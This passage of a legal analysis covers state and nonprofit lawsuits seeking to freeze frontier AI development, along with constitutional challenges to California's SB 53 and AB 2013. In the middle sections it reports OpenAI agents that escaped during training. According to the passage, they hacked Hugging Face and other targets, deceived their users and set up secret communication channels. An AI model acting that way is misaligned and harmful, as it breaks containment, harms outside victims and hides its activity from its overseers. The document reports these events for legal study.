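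Less than three weeks later, Florida asked the state judge for a temporary injunction to last until the end of the trial. Besides the bar on new models, OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its risks at every login and keep it from speaking in the first person, according to WPTV (2026). WLRN reported that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote that AI companies had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their call. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times reported that training resumed on 1 October.

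The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and their attorneys general come from both parties. Nebraska's complaint also relies on a state law about designing online services for children, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, and some of the other states want OpenAI to delete data it took from minors. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and concedes that "no system is perfect".

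The nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents them. They want an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the order would also forbid work on AI that improves itself without human oversight. The companies could keep selling their current models.

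California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, using the same two legal theories. He wants the company to change how it tests its models but has not asked for a freeze.

### Why these suits may get further than Hunt's

Hunt lost partly because the harms he feared would affect him no differently from anyone else in Hawaii. An attorney general doesn't have that problem, because the state sues on behalf of the public and can base its suit on harm that everyone shares.

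The states also allege injuries that have already happened, including deaths. If a judge finds that OpenAI broke the law, the judge can then ask what order would prevent it from doing so again. Courts are more familiar with that question than with whether AI might one day destroy the state.

A plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not make good later. According to WPTV's account of the motion, Uthmeier argues that this rule does not apply when the state enforces a statute that expressly provides for injunctions, as Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act does, and that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. If the judge agrees, Florida would not have to argue about how soon a catastrophe might come, but it would still have to show that developing a new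 model probably violates a consumer protection law.

The nonprofits have no such public role. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News. California's Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Federal courts have become less willing to accept such claims. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing through its own spending.

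The California rule counts a group's spending only if it serves a mission the group already had and responds to the practice in question. The cost of the lawsuit does not count. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, can plausibly argue that AI pulled it away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI may find that harder to argue because its regular work is warning about AI.

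New Mexico's recent case against Meta shows how much a state can win in its own courts. The state kept its suit out of federal court, and in August 2026 it obtained a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty. The penalty equals 75,000 violations at New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 each. At Florida's maximum, the same number of violations would cost $750 million. Neither award required Meta to stop developing a technology.

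### Public nuisance, element by element

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. The classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that poisons the air. In California a plaintiff has to prove roughly four things:

1. Something injures health or obstructs the use of property.
2. It affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.
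3. The interference is substantial and unreasonable, which means that its seriousness outweighs the usefulness of the conduct.
4. The defendant created it or helped to create it.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first element reasonably well, because it interfered with a company's use of its own computers. The second element is harder to meet because one hacked company is not a community, so the plaintiffs need to show either a pattern of attacks or an attack that reached many people. The evidence of a pattern is stronger than it was in July, because Florida's motion also describes a May attack on RubyGems, a service for software developers, and a June breach of an Australian government website that held private healthcare information.

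On the third element, the companies can point to their models' usefulness. This is a better defense of the models than of a poorly contained test environment, which benefits nobody. A judge could therefore find OpenAI's testing practices unreasonable without finding its research unreasonable.

The fourth element depends on whether the case concerns misuse or loss of control. When OpenAI's own agents break into another company, no outsider's decision comes between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and the nonprofits rely on that law. Developers may still dispute causation and foreseeability. When a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer will say that the criminal caused it.

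California's lead-paint case, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), gives the plaintiffs limited support. An appeals court held manufacturers liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there. OpenAI knows that some people will ask ChatGPT about weapons, but it does not advertise ChatGPT for that purpose.

In California, a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if the nuisance injures that party in some special way. The nonprofits appear to avoid this requirement by treating the nuisance as one of the wrongs that make the companies' conduct unfair competition.

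### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It also lets a court issue an injunction against someone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice. That wording helps the nonprofits, who want to stop models that don't exist yet.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. The obvious candidate is California's ban on unauthorised access to computers, but its main offences require a person to act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The rule against blaming the AI stops OpenAI from using the agents' independence as a defence, but it may not satisfy the requirement that a person acted knowingly.

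Unfairness is more flexible and less predictable. California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for it when the plaintiff is not a business rival. Some weigh the harm to the public against the usefulness of the practice, while others look for a public policy tied to a specific law. The nonprofits seem to have prepared for the second test. According to Athrappully, they cite public policies of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from intruders.

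The companies could also cite the first of these policies in their defense. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and they will argue that it gives a judge no basis for ordering a freeze. The Supreme Court of California held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But it also held that the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it, and SB 53 does not declare any model safe to build.

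Florida's statute uses a similar idea of unfairness. A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. But Florida must first show that the conduct is "trade or commerce", which the act defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Training a model that nobody can buy yet is not on that list. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of designing and offering a product without adequate safety testing. Florida's best argument is that the next model will be another such product.

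The Florida act also excludes claims for personal injury or death. That may not prevent the state from getting an injunction, but OpenAI can argue that legislators never meant a consumer law to deal with mass casualties.

### The companies' warnings as evidence

The plaintiffs in all these cases quote the defendants. The nonprofits cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They also allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Courts generally admit a party's own statements against it, so the hearsay rule will not exclude most of these quotations.

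The warnings are good evidence of knowledge, which matters in Florida because the $10,000 penalty applies only if a defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The warnings are much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI and every developer, so a judge can't use it to estimate how much risk Anthropic's next model would add. Altman made his remark in June, six months before OpenAI announced its founding, and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hunt, who quoted the remark in Scientific American, thought he was probably joking.

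Florida cites a more specific warning from Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". His warning concerns one company and a short period, and he has a duty to oversee that company. Florida also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people will be able to control it. A judge could ask OpenAI to make that case for its next model.

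Even so, admitting that something is dangerous does not make it illegal. Florida's complaint, for example, cites human extinction in its defective design claim as a risk that outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. But the state seeks only damages under that claim, and the risk of extinction has not caused any losses.

Using warnings this way may also discourage people from giving them, because a company whose executives had never mentioned the danger would be harder to sue. Judges can reduce this effect by relying more on test results and incident records than on interviews.

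### From past harms to future models

Most of the injuries in the states' complaints come from conversations with chatbots. Florida links several of them to GPT-4o and says OpenAI compressed the model's safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. If that is true, it supports an order for proper testing, age checks and warnings, but it does not show that the next model will be worse. The next model might well be safer, and a freeze would leave the public with the current one and its faults.

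The runaway agents are a better link to future models, because they escaped during the development process that the plaintiffs want to stop. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes a Kansas court filing about agents that hacked companies, deceived their users and set up secret channels of communication. OpenAI did not learn of the agents' Australian breach until about two months after it happened, and it told the government in September through a routine inbox for security reports.

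In Florida's evidence, most of the injuries inside the state involve a chatbot already on sale, while most of the incidents that bear on development had victims elsewhere. This evidence may persuade a judge that OpenAI is careless, but an injunction is supposed to match the violation the plaintiff proves.

None of these incidents shows that a future model would help someone make a pathogen. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* lists both bioweapons and cyberattacks in describing the nonprofits' case. A court could decide the cyberattack part on a record of real intrusions, but for bioweapons it would have to rely on expert forecasts and laboratory trials whose results are still ambiguous.

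### The defences

The companies will argue that they make a lawful product. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. The court reasoned in part that nuisance law is not meant for lawful products and that the company no longer controlled its drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI can use the first argument, but the second weakens its defense, because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls and the company can change or withdraw the service at any time. A developer that publishes its model's weights is closer to Johnson & Johnson's position.

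The companies will also call the harm speculative, but state courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site above an old coal mine and required the owner to dig up the waste, although the site had state permits and nothing had leaked. Experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. One judge added that a court should be able to act on a lower probability of harm if the harm would be devastating enough. The AI plaintiffs need this principle, but it comes from a separate opinion in another state. They also don't yet have experts who can explain how the harm would happen, as the engineers in *Wilsonville* could.

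In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that AI safety is a matter for Congress and the president. State courts also hear similar objections. When Miami-Dade County sued gun makers, a Florida appeals court held in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001) that judges may not regulate an industry through an injunction. Florida trial judges have to follow that decision unless their own appeals court disagrees with it, so it may be the biggest legal obstacle to Uthmeier's motion. He can reply that the county had no comparable statute to rely on. California judges may also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy.

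The wording of the proposed orders adds to this difficulty. A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so it has to know what the injunction forbids. "More capable" could mean better at coding, better at biology or a higher average score across many tests, and a new model may improve on one of these and get worse on another. There is no accepted test for whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values, so the eight states' condition could work as a ban. According to news accounts of its motion, Florida wants independent approval but doesn't specify who would give it or what standard they would apply.

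The order Florida seeks on development would also let one state control work that affects the whole country. Florida limits its request about minors to Florida, but a model in training has no separate Florida version, so that order would stop work in California for customers everywhere. A court can order a company within its jurisdiction to act outside the state, but whether Florida's consumer law can forbid research in San Francisco is a separate question. Altman has also reserved the argument that Florida's courts lack jurisdiction over him personally. The nonprofits chose a better forum, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

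Finally, an order against some companies doesn't bind the others. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has told Florida it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits partly address this by suing five developers, but Chinese companies that publish their weights would continue. As in Hunt's case, this weakens an order meant to prevent misuse more than it weakens one meant to stop runaway agents.

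Developers may also raise a free-speech defence. OpenAI has done so against a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a similar case against Character.AI on free-speech grounds, and treated the company's chatbot as a product. Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, considers the ruling notable, though she works for one of the groups that brought the case. The ruling was an early decision by a single trial judge, and it concerned what a chatbot tells its users rather than the training of a new model.

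### An order short of a freeze

Courts can order measures short of an immediate shutdown. In the 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. A federal trial judge ordered the plant to shut down immediately. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court agreed that the fibres were a legitimate health concern but found no proof that the danger was imminent. It gave the company a reasonable time to switch from dumping waste in the lake to disposing of it on land.

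A comparable order for OpenAI might keep its agents off the internet during training until an outside expert had tested the barriers, and require prompt notice to anyone the agents attacked. Evidence of past intrusions would directly support the order, and the judge could tell whether the company had complied. The order would not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction, and it would harm the company far less than a freeze, which matters because a judge weighs the harm to each side. However, it would do little to stop people from using a chatbot for help with a nerve agent.

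## Could the state safety laws be struck down?

AI companies can ask courts to strike down the laws that regulate them, but no court has yet ruled on whether California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 is constitutional. The main threat to all three is a First Amendment challenge, because these laws work largely by making developers publish information. Opponents could also argue that one state has no authority to regulate a national industry.

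### When can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. Governments still routinely require companies to disclose information, such as ingredients and side effects, and courts have upheld many of those rules. Judges apply one of three levels of review, some stricter than others, and the level they choose often determines whether a rule is upheld.

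| Level of review | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial, and rules that favour a viewpoint | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, so that no less restrictive measure would do |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
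| *Zauderer* review, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The law is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome |

The narrowest definition of commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in California, also counts facts that help people decide whether to do business with a company as commercial speech.

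The limits of *Zauderer* review are unsettled. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required pregnancy centres to give, because abortion is a controversial topic. Lawfare explains that companies can now argue for tougher review of even a factual disclosure if its subject is controversial.

### X.AI v. Bonta

The leading AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which addresses training data rather than catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the developer of any generative AI system publicly available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who work for a group that supports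 the law in court, compare the summary to an ingredient label in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It made three claims:

- **Speech.** The law forces xAI to speak, and does so because California dislikes the viewpoints in some training data. On this theory strict scrutiny applies.
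- **Property.** Publishing trade secrets destroys their value, so the state is taking property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "dataset" and "data point" don't tell a company what it has to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the required summaries are commercial speech because they help customers compare products. As evidence of political motive, xAI cited a remark about biased data, but the remark came from a labour federation that backed the bill, not from a legislator or the law's text. Bernal was tempted to apply *Zauderer*, but he chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer*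 outside misleading advertising.

Even at that level, he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of succeeding, though this was less than the likelihood it needed for a temporary order. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to customers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

The property claim failed because xAI described the industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data, though Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. Mondaq (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. It also suggests a better version of the claim, which is that AB 2013 covers systems released before the law existed, when developers had no warning that they would have to disclose anything. On vagueness, Bernal thought the list of topics made the duty clear enough, and noted that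 xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026)).

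### What a broad ruling would do to SB 53

A win for xAI on its property or vagueness claims would probably not affect SB 53, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and is worded differently. The speech claim is a greater threat to state laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a ruling applying strict scrutiny could put disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois at risk.

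If the Ninth Circuit held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state makes an AI company disclose information about its models, SB 53's requirements to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports would be immediately vulnerable. Without the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow it would mean little, because a developer could avoid it by not publishing one. A company could also challenge the requirement to report incidents, since those reports are compelled speech even though they go to the state and not the public. The whistleblower protections would be much safer, since they mainly stop a company from punishing its employees.

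The ruling would not bind federal judges in New York or Illinois, who are bound by other appeals courts. But developers could use its reasoning in those courts, and the judges could find it persuasive.

Such a sweeping ruling is unlikely. A three-judge panel has to follow its court's earlier published decisions, and two of these favour disclosure. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report price information to the state. It applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected a property claim. Nine days before the xAI hearing, it let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions.

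Even if xAI loses its challenge to AB 2013, SB 53 could still be struck down. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose what data they used, which is a matter of past fact. SB 53 also requires them to report on dangers that may never materialise, and the climate decision treated predictions very differently from facts.

### When a disclosure becomes an opinion

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed and blocked the reports on those categories, reasoning that a company that defines hate speech is taking a position on a contested political question. It applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have demanded less, for example by requiring platforms to say only whether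 they moderated a category, not how they defined it.

SB 53 has a similar structure. The state defines the categories of danger, and the developer must explain what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model exceeds them.

The November climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, bears even more directly on SB 53. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes how the judges divided three kinds of disclosure:

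- Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys are facts that matter to investors, so they are commercial speech. These reports probably survive intermediate scrutiny.
- Emissions by suppliers and customers depend on "diffuse third-party conduct", so reports on them are not commercial speech and probably fail strict scrutiny.
- Reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to a company also probably fail strict scrutiny.

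The third holding is the worrying one for SB 53. The climate-risk law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to explain how climate change should affect their plans. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw these disclosures as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state had chosen.

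A lawyer attacking SB 53 would say the same of catastrophic risk. Whether a model will help somebody kill more than 50 people is a forecast, and experts disagree about both the answer and how to reach it. The legislature chose the categories of risk and the numerical thresholds. Politicians are now divided on the subject, yet a developer that thinks the idea of catastrophic risk is overblown must still publish a plan for managing it.

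California would answer that SB 53 requires developers to report their conduct rather than their beliefs. A company knows which tests it ran, what the results were and which filters it has switched on. The law doesn't make the company call its model dangerous, and the company can write that it considers the risk negligible. Most of the dispute is also about evidence rather than values. Whether a novice with a chatbot can grow a virus is an empirical question, though nobody has settled it.

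California has already tried this answer, and the court was not persuaded. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* recounts the state's argument that a company can disclose supply risks from the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war. California would have to show that an AI developer's assessment of its own product is closer to an emissions figure than to a climate forecast.

That is easier for some parts of SB 53 than for others. No court has applied these precedents to the law, so the last column is a rough judgement.

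| What SB 53 requires | Closest precedent | Danger of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Training-data summaries | Low |
| Reports to the state on incidents that caused harm | Drug-price reports | Low |
| The role of outside evaluators | A company's own emissions | Low |
| How the developer sets thresholds and chooses protections | Content-moderation reports | Moderate |
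| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | High |

The court's reasoning about suppliers creates a further problem for disclosures about misuse, because misuse also depends on what outsiders do. Reports on loss of control are more like reports on a company's own emissions, because they concern the developer's own system. California can reply that companies had to collect or estimate their suppliers' emissions, whereas a developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities.

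It is also unclear whose purchase SB 53 is meant to inform. Someone choosing a chatbot to write emails has little reason to care whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent. The information matters most to people outside the transaction, which is the original argument for regulating these companies but makes it harder to defend the disclosures as commercial speech. Investors have more reason to care, since a catastrophe could ruin the company they own. However, the climate ruling was 2–1, and the dissenting judge thought that information does not become commercial speech because investors are interested in it (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)). A larger panel or the Supreme Court could adopt that view.

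Even under intermediate scrutiny, California would need evidence that disclosure works. In the climate case, the state had studies showing that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no comparable study has measured whether publishing a framework makes a model safer.

Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest, but California would struggle to show that it had no less restrictive option. In the climate case, the court suggested two such options, voluntary disclosure and direct regulation of emissions. By the same logic, a state could require filters on weapons requests instead of reports about filters. SB 53's light requirements, which won over the governor, could therefore count against it in court. But a stricter law would also face a speech challenge. In a suit against Colorado,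 xAI argues that making a company retrain or constrain its model also compels speech.

### What the December 2025 order can do

The federal government has objected to state AI laws on other grounds. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considers a patchwork of excessive state regulation. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that, under the attorney general's memo of 9 January 2026, the task force can challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are otherwise illegal.

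The order does not cancel any state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency makes a rule using powers that Congress gave it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the example of airlines, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating prices and routes. Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier AI. Until it does, the administration has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, and companies have to keep obeying that law unless a court blocks it. In MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, says that the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge these laws without Congress. If he means the government can never sue, he goes too far, but he is right that an order creates no new legal grounds for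 winning.

The order can still pressure states. Under it, states with laws the administration considers onerous could lose some federal broadband money. It also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, although it is doubtful that a communications regulator has power over AI models.

The first target was a Colorado law that required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The department argued that the law permitted discrimination because it exempted efforts to increase diversity (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado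 AI Act*, the state then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026)).

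Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The discrimination argument from Colorado would not work against them, since a rule about nerve agents does not treat people differently by race or sex. The laws also don't contradict any federal frontier-safety regulation, because none exists yet. A federal suit would therefore most likely be based on interstate commerce.

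### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

xAI used it against Colorado in two ways. It said the law reached beyond the state's borders, because it applied to any system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. It also said the law failed a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

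Both arguments became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all its pork comes from other states. Farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose the California market. The Court let the ban stand and refused to invalidate a state's law just because it had large effects outside the state.

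SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork rule. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California, so the state is not shifting the burden onto outsiders. Publishing a document also costs far less than rebuilding pig barns. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some force, since New York and Illinois add further duties, but a developer can obey all three laws at once. For example, an incident report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's longer one. The objection would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

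SB 53 is most vulnerable to challenge where it covers work done entirely outside California. New York's law requires a model to have some link to the state, but California's definition of a frontier developer has no such limit. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there could cite *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California could not demand royalties on art sold in other states just because the seller lived in California. A court could accept that argument and still let California apply SB 53 to models that companies build or offer in the state.
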